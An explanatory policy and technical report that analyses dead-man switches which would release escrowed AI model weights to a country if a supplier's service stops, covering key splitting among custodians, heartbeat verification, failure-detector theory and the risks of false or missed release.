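# Dead-man switches that release AI model weights when service stops, and the risk of false triggering

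## What the switch is and why a country might want one

The most capable AI models come from a handful of companies in the United States and China. Most other countries rent access to them, with firms and ministries sending requests over the internet to computers that the developer controls. Under several proposals, a country would accept its dependence on a foreign supplier, or agree not to build rival systems, in return for a promise of continued access. A dead-man switch for model weights would be one way to back that promise. The supplier would hand over a locked copy of its model in advance, then prove at regular intervals that the country still had service. If the proofs stopped, the copy would unlock.

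The terms of the bargain vary. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, describes a scenario in which aligned states commit fully to one superpower's AI ecosystem in exchange for guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs. Judith Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, wants European governments to make room for American data centres in return for firm access agreements. The research group Forethought sets out the harshest terms in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which sketches a US-led treaty body with a monopoly on the most advanced AI. A country outside that body would count as "in good standing" only if it verifiably refrained from training any model above a set amount of computation (10²⁷ operations in the draft) without permission. Its rewards would include a share of the profits and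 cheap but restricted use of the body's models. A country that signed this would have given up developing a comparable system of its own, so losing access later would hurt it far more than losing an ordinary subscription.

Under such a deal, the country usually receives hosted access, and the model itself stays with the supplier. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the long list of numbers produced by training. A developer stores them in what amounts to a single computer file, as *Certified Safe* (2024) explains, and obtaining that file is equivalent to having trained the model oneself, without the hundreds of millions of dollars that training costs. As long as the file stays on the developer's machines, the developer can monitor use, limit or revoke access, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls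 as safety tools, which they are, but they also make possible a cutoff, meaning a deliberate decision by a supplier or a government to end or suspend a dependent country's access.

The obvious alternative to a switch is to hand over the weights at the start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers this for a model that several states build together. A licensed body in each participating state would receive the weights and serve local users. This would give each state access immediately, but the supplier would also lose its leverage immediately, and a company that makes its money selling access to a closed model has little reason to agree.

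### Why a written promise may not be enough

A supplier's contractual promise never to cut a country off may not hold. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the vendor of a closed model keeps the authority to change or withdraw the service whatever its current usage policy says. Even a supplier that intends to keep its promise may be forced to break it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that a government can withdraw a hosted model by administrative order, without notice and usually without any contractual remedy for the customer, as happened in June 2026, when a US export order led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models for everyone.

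Woodward and Rogoyski draw a comparison with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility led Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that assurances between states are "never fully credible". They think the problem is worse for AI because private firms own the capability and owe duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

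So the promise needs backing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, suggests securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats in trade policy. Escrow is another kind of backing, in which a third party holds something valuable and hands it over when agreed conditions are met. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines escrow as a way for the United States to make a different promise believable, that it will hold back its own AI development. The state would deposit resources that it loses if it breaks its word, and it could in principle raise the deposit until others believed the promise. This has serious difficulties, since any politically possible deposit may look small beside what powerful AI offers, and a state with powerful AI might be able to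 steal the deposit back.

Weights look like a better deposit than money when the deposit needs to be large, because the supplier can keep using its own copy while the other sits in storage. The supplier therefore gives up little as long as the promise holds. If the promise is broken, the country receives the model it has lost. Theft remains a worry, since a government that is ready to cut off an ally may also be ready to seize or destroy the deposit.

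### Deposit, heartbeat, timeout, release

The supplier would encrypt a copy of its model weights and deposit it with custodians, independent parties who hold the file or shares of the key that unlocks it. At fixed intervals, the supplier would send them a heartbeat, a signed message showing that the beneficiary (the country or body promised access) still has service. Each heartbeat restarts a clock. If the clock reaches a set limit, called the timeout, before another heartbeat arrives, the custodians release the key and the beneficiary can run the model on its own machines. A cautious design would add a deliberation period between the timeout and the release, so that a supplier with a broken server would have time to show that service continues.

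A dead-man switch reverses ordinary escrow. Codekeeper, a company that sells escrow for AI systems, accepts deposits that include model weights, but it releases nothing until it has checked a request against the conditions in the agreement. The customer must show that the supplier has failed, and the deposit stays shut during any delay or dispute about what happened. This is tolerable for a business whose software vendor has gone bankrupt, because a bankruptcy is easy to establish. A country in a quarrel with a foreign government would have a harder time, because the supplier may say that the interruption is temporary, and the escrow agent may be subject to the government that ordered the interruption.

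A dead-man switch requires the supplier to prove every day or every week that service is continuing. If the proof stops, the deposit opens without anyone sending a command. This is useful because a supplier in the middle of a cutoff may be unwilling to send one or under orders not to. However, the custodians learn very little from a lost heartbeat, because it looks the same whether a ministry has banned the service or a technician has let a certificate lapse.

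### Similar names, opposite effects

A dead-man switch usually stops a machine. On a train, for example, the brakes come on if the driver lets go of a handle. Writers on AI safety have applied the idea to AI systems, with a switch that cuts power to the computers if a human operator doesn't reset a timer.

A related proposal would build the condition into the chip. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* recounts that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would stop computing without a valid operating licence.

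Both devices respond to silence by locking something, so a false alarm only interrupts work until the operator finds the fault and resets the timer or renews the licence. The switch for weights releases them instead, so the ordinary fail-safe rule that any doubt should trip the switch is wrong for it.

### No published proposal of this kind

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a proposal for a switch that releases AI model weights when a supplier's service stops, and no supplier is known to operate one, although the parts exist separately.

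Forethought's treaty sketch comes closest to a dead-man switch in how it handles weights. It would encrypt them, distribute the parts among the founding members and allow decryption only if two-thirds of those members agreed. But release would depend on a vote rather than a stop in service, and the purpose is to prevent the United States from seizing the project for itself. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that hardware that enforces custody of weights could give states a basis for verifiable commitments about access, though it does not propose releasing weights when service stops.

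A newsletter post from Forethought describes a much more violent way to penalise a cutoff. In its hypothetical deal, middle powers, countries with real economic weight but no frontier AI developer of their own, keep supplying the United States with advanced chips in return for access to frontier AI. To guard against a change of mind in Washington, the post suggests that the allies should hold kill switches on American data centres and destroy those centres if access ends. It credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Unlike a dead-man switch that releases model weights, this arrangement requires the allies to decide when to act and leaves them without a model.

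Banerjee, Bozhko and colleagues (2026) describe *Dead Man's Switch Cryptography* as the first formal study of dead-man switches. They define a switch with two modes, one that releases a secret to named recipients when its sole keeper dies and one that provably destroys it. Their work covers secrets in general, not model weights specifically. A keeper's death is also a far simpler event than the end of a service, because a service that stops may resume a few hours later.

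### Which risk the switch would answer

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI strategy for middle powers, sorts the risks of importing AI into three levels and insists that a remedy for risks at one level may not reduce those at another.

The mildest is gouging, where the supplier raises its prices or, the next year, stops selling the country the full-strength version. Leicht proposes avoiding lock-in through data-centre deals that do not tie a country to one model provider, and surrounding software that lets users switch models.

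Leicht next considers a squeeze on supply, which he compares to the actions of OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. Running AI models for customers takes large amounts of computing power, and the exporter can always use that power for something else, such as its own training runs or its domestic users. It can also restrict supply to raise the price and claim a shortage that no contract covers. Leicht proposes spreading purchases over many providers and locations, and perhaps building some computing capacity at home, though that is expensive.

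The most serious level is an outright cutoff, with Russia as the example of an exporter that does this. Leicht, writing before June 2026, called it a nuclear option that would wreck the exporting country's credibility and its companies' finances for a long time. He does not think an importer can avoid the risk entirely, but it can run its most sensitive applications on secure national infrastructure, under suitable contracts with developers, and support a fallback developer in a closely allied country. His example is the French company Mistral, whose models trail the frontier but would still be available.

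A plain dead-man switch protects only against a cutoff. If the supplier doubles its price or halves the speed, the beneficiary still has service, so the heartbeats remain accurate and the switch does not trigger. A supplier could gradually make the service nearly worthless to a country without missing a heartbeat. The definition of service that the heartbeat attests to could cover some of these changes, but the custodians would then have to judge prices and response times, and they could more easily be wrong about those than about whether service had stopped.

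Even in a cutoff, a country could not use the released weights without enough computers to run them. Leicht remarks that a country cannot stockpile AI capability. A deposit of weights is only a partial stockpile, because it includes the model file but not the computers. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the developer of Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model with openly published weights, recommends at least 64 linked accelerator chips to run it. Meeting a whole country's demand would take many times that number.

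Openly published models are also the main alternative to the switch. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to ensure that organisations have at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, plus an open-weight model stored locally with the hardware to run it. Such a model needs no custodians or heartbeat, since the country already has the weights. Depositing a closed model is worthwhile only to the extent that it is better than the open ones, and that gap changes over time. On a simulated attack against a corporate network in July 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. For everyday uses the difference may hardly matter. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* judged during the June shutdown that Europe was not yet significantly worse off,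 partly because other models were good enough for most current applications.

Some critics would reject the bargain that a switch is meant to insure. Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks Leicht's strategy, arguing that staking Europe's industry on integration with American laboratories leads to further capture. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, want mid-sized economies to pool computing power, energy and talent and build frontier models together, because access alone gives a country no say in how a model is trained or controlled. A switch resolves neither objection, and it might strengthen Caffarra's by making dependence feel safer. Its advantage is its low cost to the beneficiary. Tom Reed, summarising an interview with Leicht, puts an allied frontier model at roughly $500 billion and calls it the only true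 hedge if the United States restricts access and bargaining fails. A deposit would cost the beneficiary a tiny fraction of that, but most of the risk would fall on the supplier and on anyone the released model might harm.

### False release and missed release

The switch can fail in two ways. A false release happens when the custodians release the weights although no cutoff covered by the agreement has taken place. This can happen if a fault stops the heartbeat, nobody corrects it in time, and the custodians hand over the key while the service is running normally. A missed release happens when the weights stay locked after a real cutoff, perhaps because a government forces the supplier to keep sending heartbeats or because the custodians refuse to act.

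A missed release can do great damage. Woodward and Rogoyski stress the harm to a state shut out of the frontier for months or years while capabilities grow quickly. But the file is still in storage unless someone has destroyed it, so the custodians can open it a month late. The two governments can also settle and restore the service.

Nobody can undo a false release. Once another party has the weights, the developer loses all control over that copy. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the new holder can retrain the model for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper hardware and pass it on, all without the developer's help or knowledge. Changing the key afterwards doesn't help, because the unlocked file no longer needs one. Releasing the weights to one government instead of the whole world limits the exposure at first. *The Closing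 Window* (2026) allows that authorities might then prevent further spread, but verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult. Licence terms are also weak protection. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's openly published models, although Meta's licence expressly prohibited such use.

The harm from a false release depends on the model. If equally capable weights are already public, the supplier loses revenue but little else changes. But governments are most likely to restrict the models they consider dangerous. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the abilities that justify restriction, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing working attacks on them, are also the ones allied defenders need. A country would therefore want the switch most for the models whose accidental release would do the most harm.

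## How a heartbeat switch for model weights would work

Cryptographers and AI auditors have built or described most of the parts that a dead-man switch for model weights would need. A reference design that combines these parts has one supplier, one beneficiary and seven custodians, any four of whom can open the deposit. No one has tested the design as a whole, and its numbers are only examples.

### Locking the weights and splitting the key

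The supplier encrypts the weights with a random key and gives each custodian a copy of the encrypted file. It then splits the key, a short number, into seven shares using a scheme by the cryptographer Adi Shamir. Any four shares are enough to rebuild the key, but three reveal nothing about it. *On Secure Workflow Decentralisation on the Internet* (2010) describes the result as a distributed safe, which participants who distrust one another can open only by cooperating.

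In a smaller version with three custodians and a quorum of two, suppose the key is 7. The supplier draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each custodian a different point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two custodians can draw the line through their points and read the key off the axis. A custodian with a single point can draw a line from it to any height on the axis, so one share reveals nothing. For a quorum of four, the supplier uses a cubic curve, y = key + ax + bx² + cx³, with a, b and c picked at random, because it takes four points to determine a cubic. Real systems keep only the remainders after division by a large prime number, because ordinary whole numbers would leak hints about the key.

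A dishonest supplier could hand out false shares, and nobody would notice until the release failed. Verifiable secret sharing lets the custodians check their shares when they receive them. *A Novel Approach for Verifiable Secret Sharing* (2012) extends the check to the shares that custodians later submit, which would expose a custodian who tried to sabotage a release. Custodians will retire or lose their independence over the years. The general design by Banerjee and colleagues allows for this by passing the shares from one committee to the next, under the control of the person who set up the secret.

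Four corrupt custodians could still open the deposit early. The supplier can prevent them from reading the weights by adding an inner lock that only the beneficiary's private key opens. The beneficiary would still need four custodians to open the deposit. *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets* (Prost, 2026) uses a similar arrangement for wills, with a key made from two halves that are useless on their own.

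*ETHTID* (2021) describes Kill Cord, a 2018 project that combined split keys with a heartbeat on a small scale. It distributed shares of a key among computers on the Ethereum blockchain and paid them to publish their shares at a set time. The key's creator could postpone that time by checking in.

### Why time-lock encryption cannot replace the custodians

Custodians can make mistakes, collude or give in to pressure, so a designer would prefer to do without them. Time-lock encryption, which keeps a file unreadable until a chosen date, seems to make this possible. In the version that Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler describe in *tlock*, a network of organisations called the League of Entropy publishes a new digital signature every 30 seconds. Each signature corresponds to a set time and unlocks anything that people have encrypted to that time. The organisations don't need to know that any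 such file exists.

The network has no information about the file, so it cannot take account of whether service continues. If the supplier locked the weights until 1 January and published the encrypted file, anyone could open it on 1 January even if the service had run without interruption. Gailly and colleagues write that after the set time "even the encryptor cannot prevent decryption". The Timevault tool from drand, the software project behind the network, makes a message readable at a set time that a heartbeat cannot postpone, although drand calls the tool "a deadman's switch".

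The supplier could try to postpone the opening by making a new copy every month with a later date. This would work only if everyone who held the previous copy deleted it, and nobody can prove that a copy of a file no longer exists. Gailly and colleagues suggest time locks for handing over cryptocurrency. The owner locks a private key until a future date and, if the transfer becomes unnecessary, moves the money before then, which makes the old key worthless. A supplier can't cancel an old copy of the weights this way, because last month's weights are still nearly as valuable as this month's.

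Someone therefore has to withhold shares or delete old encrypted files. Withholding shares is safer because the weights stay locked if a custodian forgets to act, whereas a time-locked file that nobody deletes will open when its lock expires.

In theory, the supplier could use witness encryption, which unlocks a file when a stated condition becomes true. *Decentralized Privacy-preserving Timed Execution in Blockchain-based Smart Contract Platforms* (2019) called the implementation available at the time far from practical, with an estimated decryption time of 2¹⁰⁰ seconds. Even a fast version would need a condition that a computer could check mathematically, and whether a country still has service can't be checked that way.

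Adding a time lock could still stop a corrupt quorum from opening the deposit before a certain date, but it would create a new way to fail. According to drand's *Timelock Encryption*, if the League of Entropy shut down, its members would delete their keys, and files locked to later dates would stay unreadable. Older time locks, which rely on a long computation instead of a network, are hard to set accurately. Gailly and colleagues describe a 1999 puzzle that its author expected to last 35 years, but two separate efforts solved it in 2019.

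### Checking that the deposit is the model in use

Custodians holding an encrypted file cannot tell whether it contains the promised model, an old one or random numbers. They therefore need to run the deposited model before the supplier encrypts it, and compare its output with the answers that users in the beneficiary country receive.

A simple comparison fails because a model rarely gives exactly the same answer every time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs on the same input, even though it always picked the top-ranked next word. Chips round sums slightly differently depending on the order in which they add the numbers, and a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it.

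Their method checks one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A model normally picks tokens using random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. If the supplier discloses the seed, the tester can run a served answer through the deposited weights and check whether they would have produced the same token at each position. With an honest provider, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. Within 300 tokens, the test could almost perfectly identify a provider that had cut the precision of the weights to 4 bits, which saves computing power but lowers quality somewhat.

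Some other tests compare fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. These are less suitable for a deposit because, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out, a dishonest supplier could write any text and compute matching fingerprints afterwards. It could therefore serve a weak model and still pass by running that model's answers through the deposited one.

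In the reference design, the custodians collect the model's answers through ordinary accounts in the beneficiary country. They then run the same prompts on the deposited weights, in a room that both sides guard. If the output tokens match, the supplier encrypts the weights file in front of the custodians. Everyone also records the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

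The deposit goes out of date when the supplier updates its service, so every major update requires a new deposit, a new key and another test. A supplier that falls behind on deposits has broken the agreement, but the country still has service. A financial penalty is a better response than releasing the weights, which would only give the country the old model.

### From a missed heartbeat to release

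Each heartbeat carries a date, a serial number and a signature. The serial number prevents anyone from passing off a recorded heartbeat as a new one. The switch moves through five states.

| State | What brings it about | What the custodians do | What restores normal service status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Valid heartbeats arrive on time | Restart the clock at each one | – |
| Missed | One heartbeat is late or fails its check | Ask the supplier to send it again | The next valid heartbeat |
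| Alarm | The silence reaches the timeout | Notify the supplier, the beneficiary and each other | Evidence of service during deliberation |
| Deliberation | Follows the alarm at once and lasts a fixed time | Run their own tests and hear the supplier | Service that lasts for several heartbeats in a row |
| Release | The period ends and four custodians find no service | Hand over their shares | Nothing |

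The switch has to tolerate missed heartbeats. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer (2017), in *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks*, describe a stricter system for networks of small devices. Each device must present the last heartbeat to obtain the next one, so a device that misses a single period can never rejoin. That strictness makes sense there because someone may be taking an offline device apart. In an earlier protocol that they criticise, one faulty transmission was enough to mark a healthy device as compromised. A switch for weights should accept heartbeat 412 even if heartbeat 411 never arrived, and its timeout should be longer than the outages that ordinary faults cause.

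The last two states resemble those in Prost's inheritance protocol. When enough witnesses have reported a death, a deliberation time begins. Any movement in the owner's account during that time shows that the owner is alive and stops the process. Otherwise, the people with the shares decrypt the will. The reference design, however, requires several heartbeats in a row before it cancels an alarm, because one answered query doesn't show that a country has service. A supplier could restore access for an hour whenever the clock was about to run out.

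### Who can fake a heartbeat

A heartbeat's reliability depends on the evidence that service continues. The easiest evidence to obtain is the supplier's own statement, which proves only that someone with the supplier's signing key sent a message. A supplier that has cut off a country can keep sending that statement, perhaps under government orders, and the weights will stay locked.

The beneficiary could instead sign a receipt for the service it has received. This is better evidence, since the supplier cannot forge the signature. But if the switch relied on receipts alone, the beneficiary could gain a frontier model whenever it liked by withholding them. Combining receipts with the supplier's reports doesn't solve the problem. If the switch stays locked only while it receives both, either party can trigger it by staying silent. If one is enough to keep it locked, the supplier can block the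 release by falsely reporting that service continues.

The custodians can break the tie by sending test queries through accounts in the beneficiary country. A correct answer proves only that one account had service at one moment. The supplier can fake this evidence if it recognises the custodians' accounts or questions and keeps serving them while it cuts off everyone else. *AgentProv* (2026), which tests models on ordinary tasks that use software tools, states that it cannot detect a provider that recognises a test and replays the response pattern expected of the genuine model. It recommends fresh, private questions, which a provider cannot prepare for.

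The reference design counts a heartbeat as valid if two of the three sources agree that service continues. A supplier therefore cannot block release by lying if the beneficiary and the custodians both report a cutoff, and a beneficiary cannot force release by withholding its receipts while the supplier and the custodians report normal service. If a server breaks on the supplier's side, the receipts and test queries keep the weights locked.

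But a beneficiary that controls the national network can still cheat by withholding its receipts and blocking the custodians' queries at the same time, which would falsify the evidence from two of the three sources. The custodians would need several network routes into the country, and the supplier would need the deliberation period to show them that the service still works.

### Slower service and weaker models

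A supplier could also keep the service running but make it worse. A few test queries reveal little about throttling, because they can all succeed while the country receives a tenth of its usual volume. Signed receipts are more useful if they record how many requests the beneficiary made and how many the supplier answered. The agreement could treat service below a fixed minimum as silence and leave smaller shortfalls to ordinary penalties.

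A supplier can throttle many models without changing the volume of service, by quietly reducing the computation they spend on reasoning before they answer. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested an audit meant to detect a change of model and ignore a change of settings. The audit flagged a different model in 78% of cases, but it also flagged the same model in 61% of cases when the reasoning setting moved between minimum and high. A custodian could not tell from such a flag whether the supplier had swapped the model or reduced its reasoning. The beneficiary might object to either change, but neither would mean that service had stopped.

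Swapping in a weaker model under the same name is easier to detect, although the tests make mistakes. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, needs only the text of the answers. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for settings that affect all the answers, and counts the answers that still look out of place. A test of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. The result can depend heavily on the settings. One substitute was an older version of the model, running on its developer's own platform. When it wrote a tenth of the answers, the test caught it 42% of the time with answers limited to 30 tokens, but never with the provider's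 default settings and longer answers. With those default settings and longer answers, the test caught it only 7% of the time when it wrote a quarter of the answers.

False alarms matter more for a switch that releases weights. The 26 honest services in the study had false-alarm rates of up to 6.9%. At the highest rate, a weekly test would wrongly flag the supplier three or four times a year, so one failed test should lead only to a repeat.

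*API-TAIL* also requires the tester to have the model's weights. For a closed model, the custodians would have to keep a working copy on a guarded machine, which thieves could target. A mathematical proof that the right model produced an answer would remove the need for this copy, but full proofs are extremely slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a model that was small by the standards of 2025.

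*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead by proving only a small random sample of answers. The supplier first publishes a commitment that ties it to one model without revealing the weights. An auditor then sends queries that look like ordinary ones and asks for proofs only after the answers arrive. If the supplier cheats on a tenth of its answers and the test detects only 1% of the bad ones, about 3,000 queries are enough to catch it with 95% probability. The prototype slowed the service by about 1%. The custodians could check the deposited weights against the commitment before sealing them, so that each later proof would link the service to the stored file.

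But Guo and colleagues assume that the supplier cheats to save money, and they exclude attacks that would raise its costs. A supplier that degrades service on its government's orders may be willing to pay extra to hide the degradation.

### How many custodians can be wrong at once

The quorum protects against individual mistakes. Suppose each of the seven custodians has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that service has ended, and that their mistakes are independent. A false release happens only if at least four are wrong at the same time. The chance of exactly four being wrong is 35 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95³, where 35 is the number of ways to pick four custodians out of seven. Adding the chances of five, six and seven gives a total of about 0.02%. If the custodians made this judgement every week, they would wrongly release the weights about once a century.

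A larger quorum makes false releases rarer but makes it harder to release the weights after a real cutoff. The table adds the assumption that each custodian has a 20% chance of being unreachable or refusing to act when release is justified.

| Shares needed, out of 7 | Chance of a false release | Chance of a missed release |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38% | 0.47% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 14.8% |

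All of these figures assume that the custodians make errors independently. If all seven read the same status feed, one wrong entry misleads them all, and the chance of a false release rises from 0.02% to 5%. If three rely on one feed and the other four make their own checks, the chance is still about 0.9%, because when the feed is wrong, only one of the other four has to make a mistake to complete the quorum. Adding more custodians who read the same feed doesn't lower the risk.

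A shared cause could also stop several custodians from releasing the weights when they should. For example, four custodians in one country could receive the same court order on the same day. The custodians therefore need separate tests and network connections, and no government should have authority over four of them.

### What the beneficiary would receive

The custodians could publish the weights for everyone. The beneficiary could then run the model on its own machines or rent it from any cloud company willing to host it, so it would need relatively little computing power of its own. But nobody could undo a mistaken release. *Beyond the Binary* adds that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it, and that standard tests often fail to detect this.

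The inner lock described above limits the release to one state. After a false release, that state could promise to delete its copy, but the supplier would have to trust that promise. Before the cutoff, the state would also need to acquire enough chips to serve its own users, since the supplier's government might block chip exports too.

Depositing an older or smaller model would reduce the harm. *Position* (2025) proposes a similar measure for safety research, which would require developers to release small relatives of their frontier models after a set delay. A smaller model needs fewer chips, but an older model of the same size does not. The copy would still be as hard to recall as any other, and it might be of little use to the country. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months. If that still holds, a two-year-old deposit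 might be no better than a model the country could download for free.

The most controlled option is to run the model on sealed machines in a third country. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine a proposed security processor for AI chips. With it, a supplier could place its model on another state's machines without anyone there being able to copy the weights or remove the safeguards, and that state could still use the model privately. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a related measure called model locking, in which the weights work only in authorised facilities and only after an oversight body grants a key. In both cases the hardware would have to withstand attacks by a determined state, and Aarne and Petrie warn that an attacker might need to break into only one device to extract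 a model.

The beneficiary would need no AI chips at home, but someone would have to reserve enough of them in the host country. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers an arrangement in which the United States places chips in a country over which it has little control and keeps using them remotely. A supplier could similarly avoid leaving the reserved chips idle by running its ordinary business on them until a release transferred them to the beneficiary.

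Sealed hosting is the only one of these options that could make a false release reversible. The machines could require a licence that must be renewed regularly, and the custodians could stop renewing it once they discovered their mistake. But whoever controls the licence can also cut the beneficiary off again. Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which nobody can withdraw the shared model. This would protect the beneficiary from a second cutoff, but the supplier would have no way to correct an error.

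## What a missing heartbeat proves

Engineers have used heartbeats for decades to detect when a computer has stopped, so that other machines can take over its work. Researchers have worked out what one machine can conclude from another's silence, and most of their results also apply to the custodians of model weights. But the custodians also need to know why the service stopped.

### A stopped machine and a slow one

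Suppose one computer sends another a message every minute, and the messages stop. The sender may have crashed, but it may also be overloaded, or the network may be slow. If messages always arrive within ten seconds of being sent, the receiver can tell that something has failed slightly more than ten seconds after the missing message was due to be sent. If the delay has no upper limit, no wait is long enough to be sure, because the message could still arrive a second later.

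*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) describes a network with no limit on how long a message takes or how slowly a machine runs. The machines have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use timeouts. In such a network, one machine cannot tell whether another has stopped or is running very slowly.

From this starting point they proved that no fixed procedure can guarantee that a group of machines, each beginning with a 0 or a 1, will ever settle on the same value if even one machine might stop without warning. This holds even though the network delivers every message intact. The proof first shows that some starting position leaves both outcomes possible. It then shows that, from any such position, the network can deliver whichever message is due next, perhaps after some others, and still leave both outcomes possible. Repeating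 this step keeps the group undecided forever.

The seven custodians in the reference design would face a similar problem if they had to agree before handing over their shares. They should agree first, because the beneficiary could keep any share handed over during one alarm and use it in the next. A custodian whose vote hasn't arrived may have closed down, or may be waiting for a lawyer. However, custodians have clocks and telephones, and Fischer and colleagues note that such problems may be solvable in practice under realistic assumptions about timing. The agreement can set a deadline for votes, which ensures a decision but means that a late vote counts as missing.

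*RT-ByzCast* (Kozhaya, Decouchant and Esteves-Verissimo, 2018) studies control systems for power grids and factories, where a late message is as bad as a lost one. It proves that even an independent monitor that correctly identified every failed machine would not be enough to guarantee delivery by a fixed deadline, because a working machine may be unreachable for that long. Message losses often come in bursts, so resending a message immediately may not help. A supplier whose machines are all working could therefore still miss its deadline.

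In their solution, a machine that loses contact with too many others shuts itself down. Custodians could adopt a milder version of this rule. A custodian that receives no heartbeat and also cannot reach most other custodians probably has a fault on its own side, so it should abstain until it fixes the connection.

### Completeness and accuracy

*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) proposed giving each machine a failure detector, a component that keeps a list of the other machines it suspects have crashed. The list can be wrong, so the paper describes detectors by their completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that every machine that crashes eventually goes on the list and stays there. Accuracy limits the mistakes the detector makes about machines that are still working.

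Either property is easy to achieve alone. A detector that permanently flags every machine as suspect is complete but provides no information, while one that never flags any machine is accurate but never finds a crash. In a switch that releases weights, poor completeness leads to missed releases and poor accuracy leads to false ones.

The strictest form of accuracy requires that the detector never suspects a machine before it crashes. Chandra and Toueg consider this difficult or impossible in many practical systems, so they also define weaker forms. The weakest requires only that the detectors eventually and permanently stop suspecting at least one working machine. This is enough for a group of machines to reach agreement, as long as most of them keep working.

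They also describe a practical way to reduce mistakes. If a heartbeat arrives from a machine on the list of suspects, the detector removes the machine from the list and waits longer for its heartbeats in future. A switch could likewise lengthen its timeout after each false alarm. But a supplier planning a cutoff could stage a few harmless outages to lengthen the timeout, so the agreement would need to set a maximum timeout.

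This approach works because a wrong suspicion does little damage. Chandra and Toueg require that a working machine can carry on normally even if all the others suspect it has crashed. If the detectors keep making mistakes, the group may never decide, but its members will never reach conflicting decisions. An alarm in the reference design is similarly harmless because the custodians can cancel it when service returns, but they cannot cancel a release.

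Chandra and Toueg contrast their approach with that of Isis, an older system that forced a wrongly suspected machine to crash, so that the suspicion became true. A false release might similarly cause a real loss of service, because a supplier whose model was released by mistake could decide to stop serving the country that now holds it.

### Detection time, mistake rate and mistake duration

A promise that the custodians will notice a cutoff "eventually" is no use in a contract. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, replaced it with three quantities that an engineer can measure:

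- Detection time is how long the detector takes to suspect a crashed machine for good.
- Mistake recurrence time is the time from the start of one false suspicion to the start of the next.
- Mistake duration is how long the detector takes to correct a false suspicion.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often a detector makes mistakes. If one detector makes one 4-minute mistake every 16 minutes and another makes one 1-minute mistake every 4 minutes, both are right 75% of the time, but the second makes four times as many mistakes.

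For a dead-man switch, how long the detector's mistakes last matters more than how many it makes. A detector that is right 99.9% of the time is wrong for almost nine hours a year. If those hours are spread over several hundred false alarms of about a minute each, every alarm will end well within a six-hour deliberation period, but the switch would release the weights during a single nine-hour mistake. The deliberation period therefore has to be longer than almost all of the detector's mistakes.

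Chen and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual timeout, which restarts the clock whenever a heartbeat arrives. If one heartbeat arrives unusually quickly, the countdown to the next one starts early, which makes a false alarm more likely. They instead set each deadline at a fixed interval after the scheduled sending time. For example, if the supplier sent a heartbeat at noon every day and the margin was six hours, the alarm would sound at 6 p.m. unless that day's heartbeat or a later one had arrived. If the service stopped just after noon, the alarm would sound 30 hours later, at 6 p.m. the next day. Chen and colleagues proved that no other detector with the same heartbeat rate and limit on detection time is right more of the time.

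Fixed deadlines would improve accuracy very little for custodians, whose messages take seconds and whose timeouts last hours. But they would also prevent arguments about when the clock started, because all seven custodians would use the same deadlines.

These measures assume that a crashed machine stays crashed, but an AI service usually comes back. *On the Quality of Service of Crash-Recovery Failure Detectors* extends the measures to systems that recover, and adds a measure of how quickly a detector registers the recovery. That speed matters while the custodians deliberate, because a slow detector could lead them to release the weights of a service that had resumed an hour earlier.

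### Measuring suspicion on a scale

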